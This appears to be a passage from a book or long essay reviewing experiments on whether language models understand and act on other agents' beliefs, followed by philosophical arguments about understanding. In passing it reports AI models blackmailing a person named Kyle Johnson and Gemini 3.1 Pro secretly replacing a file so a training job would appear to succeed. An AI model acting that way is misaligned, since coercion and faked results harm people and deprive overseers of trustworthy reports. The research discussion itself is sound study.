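Explanations of behaviour also depend on how sensible an observer thinks people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this with models from 2024. They used 9,831 choices between gambles, for which they knew how often people had picked each option. A typical choice might be between a certain $5 and a 50% chance of $12. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 12 = $6 on average, so someone who maximises expected winnings will take it, but many people prefer the certain $5.

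The researchers asked each model to predict what a person would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choices that maximise expected winnings, while the choices people made had a correlation of only 0.48 with those same choices. GPT-4o therefore predicted that people would be far more rational than they were. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with what people did.

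GPT-4o may have been solving the gamble as a math problem instead of reasoning about the person. When the researchers told it to choose as if it were a participant, its answers were about as rational as its predictions. But its predictions did depend somewhat on who was choosing. When asked what monkeys would do, it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to those of the human participants.

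In the second task, the models instead saw which set of objects someone had chosen and had to infer what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, because people also assume others are rational when they interpret behaviour, even though they often choose irrationally themselves. GPT-4o therefore seems to assume rationality in both its predictions and its explanations, which makes it look more consistent than it did with the fruit and the films. Its explanations match the ones people give, which are partly mistaken.

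Some newer models make a similar error about strategy. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* describes a test in which models including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick played a game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to come closest to a fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. If the fraction is two-thirds and the others pick at random, the average will be about 50 and the best choice is about 33. If the others have worked that out too, the best choice is about 22, and so on down to zero. Real players usually stop after a step or two, but the models overestimated how far their opponents would go.

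Liu, Geng and colleagues suggest that training text may lead models to underestimate how often people make mistakes, because writers and editors remove mistakes before publication. This might also partly explain why the models judged Dr Bauer generously, though neither study tested it.

Assuming that someone acted rationally can distort a judgment of their motives, even when the reasoning from that assumption is sound. Suppose a colleague buys the more expensive of two otherwise identical train tickets. An observer who rules out mistakes has to find a reason she wanted it, and might decide that she was trying to impress someone or that she doesn't care about the company's money, when she may just have misread the prices.

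## Does a model use what it infers about another agent when it has to act?

In nearly all the tests so far, models read about Sally, Mary or Dr Bauer and answer questions without having to act on what they infer. Even the applied questions about Mary mostly call for a prediction. Priya, however, had to decide whether to fetch Tom a glass of water. She could have known that he would get thirsty and still not have used that knowledge when choosing what to do.

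Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict what another agent will do "literal theory of mind", and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent "functional theory of mind". We assume that people who can do the first can also do the second. For example, a person who notices that an opponent always plays rock will start playing paper. Language models sometimes predict what another agent will do without adapting to it, which *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the "knowing-doing gap".

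### A partner who always makes the same move

Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who made the same move every time. A win scored 1 point, a tie 0, and a loss −1, so a player who had noticed the pattern could score a point in every round. The researchers measured how often each model correctly predicted the partner's move and how many fewer points per round it scored than the best possible play. They also calculated what that shortfall would have been if the model had always played the best reply to its own predictions.

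| Player | Correct predictions | Shortfall per round | Shortfall if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller 32B version) | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |
| Simple program that learns from past rounds | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

A player choosing at random would win, tie and lose equally often, scoring a full point per round less than the best possible. Llama-2 did hardly any better, even though it correctly predicted the opponent's moves. Choosing each move a third of the time is a sound strategy against an opponent who might exploit any pattern, but it gives up easy wins against one who always plays rock.

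Playing this game well is weak evidence that a model represents its partner's mind. A language model's training prepares it very well to continue a list that reads "rock, rock, rock", and the simple program in the last row plays well without representing a partner. Riemer and colleagues accept this. They define functional theory of mind by how well an agent adapts and don't require it to represent anyone's mental state. Their results do show that a model's actions can fail to match its predictions, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the other.

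The DeepSeek model showed the opposite mismatch, playing almost perfectly while often predicting the wrong move. It could have played this well by repeating whatever had just won. Its shortfall rose to 0.906 against a tit-for-tat partner, which responded to the model's own moves.

In another version, the researchers told Llama-3 70B which move the partner was about to make. It still fell short by 0.238 points per round, or 0.153 when the prompt stressed getting the highest score. The model didn't have to infer the partner's move, so these losses can't come from a failure to understand the partner. Removing the payoff table from the prompt reduced the shortfall further, to 0.103. This result fits Riemer and colleagues' view that the models have trouble reasoning over long prompts.

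### Three proposals and a bot that never volunteers anything

A player of rock, paper, scissors only has to respond to the other person. Planning theory of mind also involves trying to change the other person's beliefs or actions, using a causal model of their mind to choose what to say or do. The blackmail of Kyle Johnson would be an example if the models had worked out what he wanted. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests for this ability under controlled conditions with a persuasion game.

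The game has three proposals, A, B and C, on a subject such as AI policy. Each proposal may raise or lower three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose A. The target knows only five of them and starts out preferring C.

Suppose the target likes safety, speed and trust equally. It gives a proposal one point for each of these it thinks the proposal will raise, and subtracts one for each it thinks the proposal will lower. The scores in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern of the games.

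| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development, and C makes models less safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also that B speeds up development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader therefore has to reveal two particular facts and withhold two others, without lying. Praising A is not enough, because A would then only tie with C, and the target keeps its first choice in a tie. Revealing everything also fails, because the target would then prefer B.

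In the main experiment, the target was a bot that always chose the proposal with the highest score. It truthfully answered the persuader's questions about its information and preferences but never volunteered either. Only facts about the proposals could change its choice, so flattery and general arguments had no effect. The persuader could see the bot's information and preferences from the start in half the games and had to ask about them in the rest.

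Random talk seldom works. Of the nine effects, two help the persuader, two spoil the plan and five make no difference. If the persuader reveals *n* effects at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is:

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in square brackets is the chance that both helpful ones have come up, given that the harmful ones have not. The result peaks at about 7.5% when *n* is 6.

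In 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of its games when it was shown the bot's mental states, but did not do reliably better than chance when it had to ask the bot about them. Moore and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with o3, a newer reasoning model, and added two versions with human targets. In one, people role-played someone with assigned likes and dislikes, and in the other they used their own preferences.

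| Target | o3, mind shown | o3, mind hidden | People, mind shown | People, mind hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| Person with assigned values | 66% | 51% | 35% | 34% |
| Person with their own values | 94% | 43% | 54% | 37% |

Against the bot, o3 did much better than people when it could see the bot's mind and much worse when it couldn't. When the bot's mind was hidden, o3 revealed an average of 5.3 facts per game and asked 4.7 questions, while people revealed 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 questions. Revealing so many facts was a poor strategy, because a persuader needs to reveal only two and must avoid revealing two others.

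People did not play the game especially well either. Some never won, a minority won every time, and on average they did no better when they could see what the bot knew and liked. Moore and colleagues suspect that many had trouble understanding the instructions.

### Why persuading people proves little

When the targets were people, o3 won more often than human persuaders in both conditions, including the hidden one, where it had done worse against the bot. Its lead was statistically significant only when it was shown the target's state of mind. These results are less certain than those against the bot. With people who used their own values, o3 played only 18 games with the target's state of mind shown and 23 with it hidden. The researchers also discarded many games in which the human target had not initially preferred the proposal that best fitted their values.

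o3 persuaded people even though it could not work out the bot's mind, partly because people, unlike the bot, mention what they care about without being asked. For example, they may wonder aloud which option is best for the environment. When the targets had assigned values that o3 could not see, it asked only 0.4 questions per game on average and still won half the time.

In a fifth of the games with assigned values, people also picked a different proposal from the one the bot would have picked, though both looked equally good on the known facts. The bot never goes along with the persuader in a tie, but a person may be happy to. When people used their own values, the persuader could also try to change what they cared about. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

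Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts as in these conversations. In the hidden condition with assigned values, o3 would have won only 2% of its games instead of 51%, so most of its success came from something the bot would have ignored. But the figure for human persuaders was also 2%, even though people won 29% of their games when they faced the bot itself. A low figure therefore shows that a persuader didn't need planning theory of mind here, but it doesn't show that they lacked it.

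Successful persuasion alone is poor evidence that a model understands people, because a model can change someone's mind with stock arguments, new statistics or a large amount of information without considering what that person believes.

### Failing to ask or failing to understand?

Moore and colleagues interpret o3's results against the bot as a sign that the model relies on associations where people use a causal model of the mind. They say o3 might instead have trouble planning several steps ahead or keeping track of what it has learned, or it might be confused by a partner as unhelpful as the bot.

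When o3 could see what the bot knew and liked, it won 65% of the games. That required working out which facts would change the bot's choice and which would spoil the plan, so o3 was capable of that calculation. Its trouble in the other games must have come from finding out what the bot knew and liked, or from using that information once it had it.

The 2025 study tested four changes to the hidden condition, with 20 games for each. In the first, the researchers described the target as an automated system and avoided words like "think". In the second, they added a hint to ask about the target's preferences. In the third, they showed the model a complete game in which the persuader asked the right questions. In the fourth, they made the model choose at every turn between asking something and revealing something. Each change increased how often o1-preview asked about everything it needed to know.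 Its success rate rose from about 20% to 60% with the example game, and to 80% with the forced choice.

So o1-preview could use the answers well enough, and its main problem was not asking for them. The changes also made GPT-4o and the Llama models ask more questions, in some cases in every game, but they won no more often, which suggests that not asking was not their only problem.

Moore and colleagues reasonably argue that asking the right questions is part of theory of mind, because a persuader who thinks of the target as having its own knowledge and wishes will want to find out what they are. But developers also train chatbots to give full answers straight away, and this habit could hide a model's understanding of other agents. The forced choice doesn't settle whether it does, because it also reminds the model that asking is worthwhile. The reminders about what Mary knew had the same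 drawback.

### Knowing the opponent and playing badly

Researchers can also examine the internals of models that play games, if the models' parameters are public. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (May 2026), Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They distinguished between what a model had observed, what it had concluded about the hidden facts of the game, and what it did.

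In the simplest of the three games, the model and an opponent each choose A or B in every round, and a table in the prompt gives the points for each combination. The opponent picks A with a fixed probability that the model has to estimate. The other two games are a version of poker and The Chameleon, in which players give one-word clues to a secret word and try to spot the one player who doesn't know it.

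The researchers trained probes to read the hidden facts from the model's activations just before it chose its move. In four of five comparisons, the probes' readings, which the researchers call the model's "internal beliefs", were more accurate than the model's answers to direct questions. A model may therefore have worked out more about its opponent than it reports.

These internal beliefs became less reliable in longer games. Early on, the model adjusted them by about the right amount after each new move, but later it adjusted them too little. In Llama, the opponent's first and latest moves were also much easier to decode with probes than the ones in between.

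To see whether the beliefs affected the model's moves, Sobotka and colleagues steered its activations towards a different belief about the opponent. In about 70% of trials of the simplest game, the model's choices moved closer to the ones it makes when that belief is true, where chance would give 50%. In poker, gpt-oss stayed at around 50%. Steering also failed in The Chameleon, but the researchers had to use a cruder method for that game, which had already been poor at identifying the secret word.

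They then calculated how many points the models would have earned in the simplest game by playing the best reply to their own internal beliefs. Playing this way would have improved the result in about 95% of games. For Llama, the improvement would have been 96% as large as with perfect knowledge of the opponent.

This is good evidence that models can fail to act on what they know, but weaker evidence about whether they understand other minds. Estimating how often someone plays A is much like estimating how often a biased coin comes up heads, and many of the games don't require even that. In the paper's example prompt, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. If the payoffs are independent random numbers, about half of all such games will have a move that is always better, and a model that gets those wrong has failed to compare numbers.

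The prompt also told the models to reply with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the internal beliefs into the prompt, the models changed their moves considerably but did not consistently earn more. As in rock, paper, scissors, knowing more about the other player was not enough, so at least part of the difficulty was in choosing a move.

### Firewood or water?

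If a model represents what someone wants but makes little use of it, researchers might be able to get the model to use it more. In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) tried this with Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in conversations where two campers negotiate over food, water and firewood. In their opening example, a model correctly answers that the other camper wants firewood, but then offers water.

Their method uses two copies of the same model:

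1. The first copy reads the conversation, and the researchers copy its activations from an early layer into the second copy.
2. They ask the second copy what each camper believes, wants and intends, and compare its answers with the correct ones.
3. They use the errors to train a small number of added parameters in the early layers of the first copy. The second copy stays as it was.
4. Finally, they ask the second copy to write the next line of the negotiation, using the improved activations.

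Li and colleagues call this steering, but the first copy learns to produce better representations for each conversation, which is different from adding a fixed direction to a model's activations.

Human judges then scored the models' replies to 100 conversations on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama's score for understanding the other camper rose from 0.165 to 0.485, and its score for negotiating strategy rose from 0.460 to 0.595. Qwen's scores rose from 0.140 to 0.565 for understanding and from 0.450 to 0.680 for strategy. For comparison, the researchers trained a version of Llama on the same data with added parameters in every layer of the second copy as well. It scored only 0.310 for understanding and 0.560 for strategy, so more training alone does not explain the improvement.

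These results show that changing a small model's representations of wants and intentions can change what it says. They don't show that the model already had the right representations and wasn't using them. Before the training, Llama correctly identified what a camper wanted only about 40% of the time, so much of the gain may have come from inferring people's wants more accurately. The judges scored single replies, so we don't know whether the trained models would have obtained more firewood.

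### A tailor, a surgeon and four words

In July 2026, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, published a test in which two players have to coordinate without communicating. One is told to be a tailor and the other a surgeon. Both see the words "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle", and they win if they choose the same one. The best choice depends on what each player knows:

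| Who knows what | Best word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | Stitches | It is connected with both jobs |
| The tailor knows the surgeon's job, but not the reverse | Scalpel | The surgeon can't take tailoring into account |
| Neither knows the other's job | Bicycle | It doesn't depend on either job |

Both players always know which of these situations they are in. When each knows the other's job, a model could reach "stitches" by word association alone. In the second situation, the same association would lead the tailor to the wrong word, so the three versions work like a set of altered stories.

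Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models, each playing against a copy of itself in ten such scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly 100% of the time in the first two situations. Most other models, which were smaller, succeeded in only 20% to 30% of games in the second situation. When neither player knew the other's job, Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew, and these smaller models almost always failed without that instruction. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time.

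We should treat Gemini's lead with some caution because the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro write the scenarios, which may reflect its own associations between words and jobs. The right answer is also debatable when neither player knows the other's job, since someone might pick "stitches" because it goes with two of the other words. Rocca and colleagues have not yet given the game to people, so we can't tell whether humans would settle on "bicycle".

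They also examined the models' written reasoning in the games that failed. When only one player knew the other's job, the most common mistakes were misjudging or ignoring what the other player knew. When neither knew, a player often chose the word for its own job as if it would be equally obvious to the other player. But in many failed games, the models described both players' knowledge correctly and still chose different words. The earlier mistakes are failures of literal theory of mind, whereas in these games the models failed to act on what they had understood. Gemini 3.1 Pro also sorted the errors, and the researchers have not yet measured how well its labels match human ones.

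### Sharing a house and a few messages

In *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), models control several agents in a simulated house. Each agent has private information, can enter only certain rooms, and can send only a limited number of messages. For example, one agent might know which object the group needs, while only another can enter the room where it is.

The researchers only accepted a task if agents could complete it with everyone's private information revealed. Failures on these tasks therefore can't be explained by models being unable to find or carry the objects. Poor planning could still explain them, because agents in the screening test already shared all their information and didn't have to decide what to put in a limited number of messages.

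In May 2026, Juneja and colleagues reported that none of seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini Pro, completed any of a set of hard tasks in all three attempts. Yet on average, the models correctly answered 45% of questions about what the other agents knew. Comparing success in all three attempts with average accuracy exaggerates the gap. Gemini Pro completed the task in 6.7% of its individual attempts and passed the belief questions in 63.3%.

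On the standard set of tasks, the gap between answering belief questions and acting disappears or reverses. Gemini Pro completed the task in 39.2% of its attempts and passed the belief questions in 27.5%, while GPT-5.4 managed 17.5% on both. The program that wrote the hard tasks had worked from a larger share of examples that current models had failed to complete. Selecting tasks this way makes models look worse at acting than at answering questions. The researchers read a sample of the failures and attributed 93% of them to problems such as withholding information a partner needed or wasting messages. Either bad planning or a poor grasp of what the partner knew could cause these problems.

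### Arranging what other people see

A fairer comparison would give the same model two matching versions of each task, one to answer and one to carry out. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (June 2026) did this with the false-belief story in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. In the version to carry out, the model has to give Sally a false belief itself, rather than read that Anne moved the marble while Sally was out. It can send people in and out of rooms and move objects, but it can't persuade anyone by talking. To succeed, it has to let Sally see the marble in the basket, send her out, and only then move the marble.

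Harder tasks involve several beliefs at once, or beliefs about beliefs, such as making Olivia think that Liam thinks the clock is in the cupboard. For the matching version, the researchers wrote a story in which the same beliefs come about and asked the model about each belief. These are the results for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs.

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Brought about every belief |
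|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

Forty people who had already passed two simple tasks of the same kind also carried out the tasks, using a screen on which they could drag people and objects around. Their success rate was higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's but lower than that of GPT-5, the only model to beat them.

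Gemini, Opus and Sonnet could often report beliefs that they could not bring about. Each pair of tasks involves the same beliefs, so the difference can't be due to one version having harder ones. The difficulty is probably in planning, since the model has to find a sequence of steps that achieves every goal at once, and a step that gives Sally the right belief may give Olivia the wrong one.

GPT-5 did not have this problem, but it brought about the right beliefs in 74 tasks where it got the matching questions wrong, and failed to bring them about in 62 tasks where it got the questions right. Slater and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at problems that come in that form. If so, GPT-5 may use somewhat different skills to arrange beliefs and to answer questions about them. Its success also varied more than people's did between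 settings such as a hotel and a wedding reception, which would be surprising if it used one general understanding of belief in all of them.

GPT-5 may also have learned a recipe, such as "send the person out before moving the object", which involves hardly more psychology than the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. To check, a tester could replace the people with cameras that photograph whatever room they are in. Leaving a camera with an outdated picture of the marble takes the same steps as leaving Sally with a false belief. A model that failed only with people would have trouble reasoning about minds, whereas failure with both would probably be due to poor planning.

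If the model succeeded equally with both, the tester would have to give the people in these tasks wishes of their own. At present they have none and go wherever the model sends them. For example, if Sally wanted her marble back, she might refuse to leave the room.

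## If a model passed every test, would that be understanding?

Suppose a future model passed every test described so far. It would follow Sally's belief however a tester rewrote the story, and explain Mary's purchase by the same principles it had used to predict the purchase. It would infer nothing from the money Daniel handed over at gunpoint, and it would find out what a stranger wanted before trying to persuade her. Most people would probably say this model understood intentions. Some philosophers would say it might understand nothing at all, an argument they made decades ago about programs that answered questions about stories.

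### A burnt hamburger

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale wrote programs that could answer questions about things a story leaves out. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people who are asked answer that he didn't. Schank's programs could do the same, using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories.

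Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used a thought experiment now known as the Chinese room to argue that giving the right answers isn't enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese, while people outside pass him batches of Chinese writing. Rules in English tell him how to match the symbols by their shapes and which symbols to hand back. He doesn't know that the batches contain a story and questions about it, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, although he doesn't understand the story. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either.

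The best-known objection is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and work entirely in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant. A critic can answer that the man's ignorance proves little. If someone asked him in Chinese why the customer left, he would give the Chinese for "because the hamburger was burnt", but if they asked in English, he would have no idea. His Chinese answers evidently depend on information that he can't report in English, and the question is whether using that information amounts to understanding.

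The example also relies on our intuition about a task that no person could do. To produce one token, Llama-3-70B does roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions. A man doing one per second would need more than 4,000 years, and it is hard to say what would or wouldn't understand Chinese by the end.

No better test would have changed Searle's mind. He also denied that a computer controlling a robot would understand, or a set of water pipes that imitates every nerve cell firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He thought that understanding depends on the brain's physical powers, and that a program doesn't gain those powers by copying the brain's pattern of activity. He accepted, however, that an artificial machine with the same powers could think.

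Even if Searle was right, his argument can't show whether a model relies on learned verbal patterns or on a causal model of the mind. The rule book in the room could list the phrases that usually go with burnt hamburgers, or it could contain rules for tracking what the customer wants and believes and using that to predict what he will do. Searle would say that the man understands nothing in either case. But the two rule books would produce different answers about a customer who likes his meat burnt, so an experiment could tell them apart.

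### Aunt Bertha's table

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine with much simpler workings. Its programmers list every typed conversation that could take place in an hour and in which one side's replies are sensible. To keep those replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the person replies, it finds a conversation that begins with those three lines, and so on.

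This machine would pass any one-hour test of conversation, including questions about Sally or Dr Bauer. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking. He compared it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant, but we can't judge the player in the middle by them. Block concluded that good behaviour is never enough for intelligence and that how a system produces it also matters. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to his paper, argues instead that the nature of the machine's verbal behaviour matters, rather than its inner workings.

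Block knew that nobody could build the machine. He roughly estimated that the table would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. That reply is fair against someone who defines intelligence as good conversation, but a language model is a real object of limited size.

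Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, calculated how soon a real table would run out. The number of possible conversations doubles with every added bit of information, so a store of S bits can cover conversations of only about log₂ S bits. Physicists' estimates suggest that the universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits. Shieber generously raised this to 10²⁰⁰:

log₂(10²⁰⁰) ≈ 664 bits

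Written English carries about one bit per character, so a table that filled the universe could cover only about 140 words, less than a minute of talk. Llama-3-70B takes up about 10¹² bits in its usual form. By the same calculation, a table of that size could cover about 40 characters, about the length of "Sally puts her marble in the basket and".

A model therefore can't store an answer for every text it might receive. Critics of the Chinese room have argued that a compact program could converse well only if it contained representations of abstract concepts and had some capacity to learn and reason. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found this reply extremely interesting but declined to take a position on whether it shows that such a program would have a mind.

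For theory of mind, the reply is weaker than it seems. A single template for the Sally story, with 100 possible names, 100 objects and 100 containers, gives almost ten billion stories if each uses two different names, one object and two different containers. A table would need an entry for each story, but one short rule, that people look for things where they last saw them, answers them all. Limited size therefore prevents a model from memorising every answer, but doesn't require it to have a causal model of the mind. If anything, limited size favours short rules, which can be shallow.

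The remedy is to test a wide range of cases. Shieber shows that if a machine replies sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, its chance of doing so in more than three-quarters of 1,000 randomly chosen ones is only about 1 in 10²⁷. Passing such a test is therefore strong evidence, but only if the tester chooses from the whole range of conversations. Most theory-of-mind tests use a few templates, so a thousand right answers may be little better evidence than one.

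### Treating a system as if it had beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took almost the opposite view from Searle's. He held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour reliably, over a wide range of situations, by assuming that it has them, and that nothing more is needed. He called this way of predicting behaviour the "intentional stance". Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, illustrate it with someone running towards a bus stop. If we suppose that this person wants to catch the bus, we can make sense of the running and predict that the runner will wave to the driver, without knowing anything about the runner's nerves and muscles.

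The best argument for this view is that behaviour is all we have ever had to judge each other by, since nobody has observed another person's belief. The obvious worry is that it attributes beliefs to too many things. Searle quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who was willing to say that thermostats have beliefs, and objects that a theory of mind should explain how people differ from thermostats. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a limiting case and thought the difference was one of degree. A thermostat's "beliefs" concern only whether the room is too warm or too cold, and a description of its wiring predicts its behaviour as well as attributing beliefs to it does.

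Block's Aunt Bertha machine, which looks up its replies in a stored table, is a harder case for Dennett. Anyone who treated the machine as having her beliefs would predict its replies perfectly. A defender of Dennett can either accept that the machine has beliefs or add that a system with beliefs must not work by looking up stored answers. The second option adds a condition about the system's inner workings, which is what Block was arguing for.

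Dennett also distinguished systems that have beliefs from systems that have beliefs *about* beliefs, and only the second kind would have a theory of mind. By his standard, we should ask whether supposing that a model has beliefs about other people's minds makes it more predictable. This worked badly for GPT-4o in the mouldy crisps example. The model answered that Mary was unaware of the mould, so someone who took it to believe this would have expected it to predict that she would pay. They would have been right only about half the time. A language model therefore does not automatically count as understanding people, even by a standard that a thermostat can nearly meet.

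### Having intentions and understanding them

Whether a model has intentions of its own is a separate question from whether it understands other people's. A cat stalking a bird has a goal, but it may have no idea that the bird has a mind. Gelpí and colleagues used a formula to infer which food someone preferred from that person's walk to the restaurants, but nobody supposes that the formula had intentions of its own.

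Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file so that a training job would appear to succeed, having predicted that its colleagues would restart the job if it were cancelled. Whether the model intended to sabotage the job depends on what it was aiming at, while whether it understood its colleagues depends on how it arrived at that prediction. These questions are separate, so someone who thinks that no machine has real intentions can still accept that a machine represents human intentions.

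Some intentions require both having a goal and understanding what a belief is. To lie to Tom, for example, Priya has to intend that he will believe something.

### What a chimpanzee can see

Researchers on animal minds have argued for decades about whether any test could distinguish an animal that understands other minds from one that only predicts behaviour. In an experiment that Brian Hare, Josep Call, Michael Tomasello and a colleague published in 2000, a low-ranking chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for food. The low-ranking chimpanzee could see two pieces, but a barrier hid one from its rival. The low-ranking chimpanzee tended to go for the hidden piece, as if it knew what its rival could see.

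Daniel Povinelli, Jennifer Vonk and other critics thought that the chimpanzee might know only how rivals behave. It could learn that dominant animals fight over food they have faced with nothing in the way, without understanding that they *see* it. A chimpanzee that understands seeing has to work out what its rival sees from the direction of the rival's face and the position of the barrier, and a chimpanzee that only predicts behaviour can use the same cues. Success in this or any other test of mind reading could therefore come from predicting behaviour alone.

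In 1998, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed an experiment to get around this problem. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles that look the same except for the colour of their rims. It can see through one pair but not the other. It then has to choose between two people, each wearing one pair. It has never watched anyone else wear the goggles, so it hasn't learned how people behave in either pair. To choose correctly, it has to use its own experience with the goggles to work out which person can see.

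Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tested great apes in a related experiment in 2019. The apes were first shown an unfamiliar barrier that looked solid from a distance. Up close, some apes found that it was solid, while others found that they could see through it. All the apes then watched a film in which an object was moved while a person was behind such a barrier. Only the apes that had found the barrier solid looked towards where the object had been, as if they expected the person to search there.

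Even if these apes had learned only that a body behind this barrier can't keep track of things, as a determined sceptic can say, they would have had to extend that rule from their own experience to a person, when they had never seen anyone else behind the barrier. Doing that is already close to understanding what seeing is.

### Goggles for a language model

The same objection applies to text. A model learns about minds from words, so when it seems to track what characters believe, it might only be tracking words. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that a language model is in an even easier position than an ape. In the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as visible as the word "crying". An ape or a child would have to infer the pain, whereas a model can learn which mental words tend to occur with which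 other words.

Researchers can keep words for mental states out of the test, as SimpleToM's stories do. They could also adapt the goggles test. A tester might give a model two new ways of receiving messages, called "dax" and "wug". Messages sent by dax arrive intact, and those sent by wug arrive as random letters. The tester never mentions the difference. Later, the model reads that Ana's colleague has moved their meeting to another room and sent her the new room number by wug. The tester then asks where Ana will go. No text in the training data connects "wug" with ignorance, so the model would have to use what happened to its own messages. The tester should swap the two names for other models, in case one of the names happens to suggest failure.

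A model could pass by following a general rule about garbled messages, just as the apes might have used a rule about bodies and barriers. But researchers can look inside a model in ways they can't with an ape. They could check whether the wug message changes the same internal signal that changes when Alice fails to see the food truck move. This would show whether the model treats these very different events as having the same effect on what someone believes, though it would not refute every sceptic.

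According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, views AI as an "alien intelligence" and also recommends investigating it with methods adapted from the study of babies and animals.

### Can text teach causes?

Many researchers would credit a language model with understanding only if it had a causal model. Muchovej and colleagues set this standard for theory of mind, and Keller and Eisenmann cite Mitchell and David Krakauer's more general definition of understanding as causal knowledge about concepts. Tiehen argues that language models can't meet the standard because they can't learn about causes.

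The argument relies on the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causal reasoning. Tiehen's example comes from Murcia in Spain, where church records from 1600 to 1836 show that the chance of rain on any day was 71% higher when people there had held prayers for rain within the past month. The prayers may have caused the rain, or long droughts may have led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. The correlation alone doesn't show which. In Pearl's notation, P(rain | prayer) is the probability of rain given that we observe people praying, and P(rain | do(prayer)) is the probability if someone makes them pray. If drought explains the pattern, rain is more likely when we observe people praying, but making them pray doesn't make it more likely.

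Tiehen then reasons as follows:

1. A system that starts with no causal assumptions can't learn causes from correlations alone.
2. Language models start with no such assumptions and learn only correlations between words.
3. Theory of mind is a causal theory, which holds for example that beliefs and desires together cause actions.
4. So language models have no theory of mind, and they pass the tests by some other mechanism.

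The second step is the weak point, because training text contains much more than a record of what tends to go with what. It also includes reports of experiments and other interventions. For example, a report that a town prayed for rain on randomly chosen days and got no extra rain describes the result of an intervention. Developers also train models by letting them act and scoring the results, so some models learn from their own interventions. Tiehen acknowledges that other researchers dispute Pearl's view of language models, and presents the paper partly as an account of what would follow if Pearl were right.

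Tiehen argues that models can't have intentions about mental states, which would prevent them from making assertions, but takes no position on whether they have other intentions. On one influential account, to assert that it is raining is to try to make a listener believe it, partly by getting the listener to recognise that you are trying to do so. Suppose the church in Murcia used a chatbot to answer requests for prayers. It could write "Please God, make it rain" whenever someone mentioned a drought, but on this view it would not be praying, because it would have no idea that anyone might understand the words and respond. Tiehen notes that the conclusion may not follow on other accounts, such as those on which an assertion simply expresses what the speaker believes.

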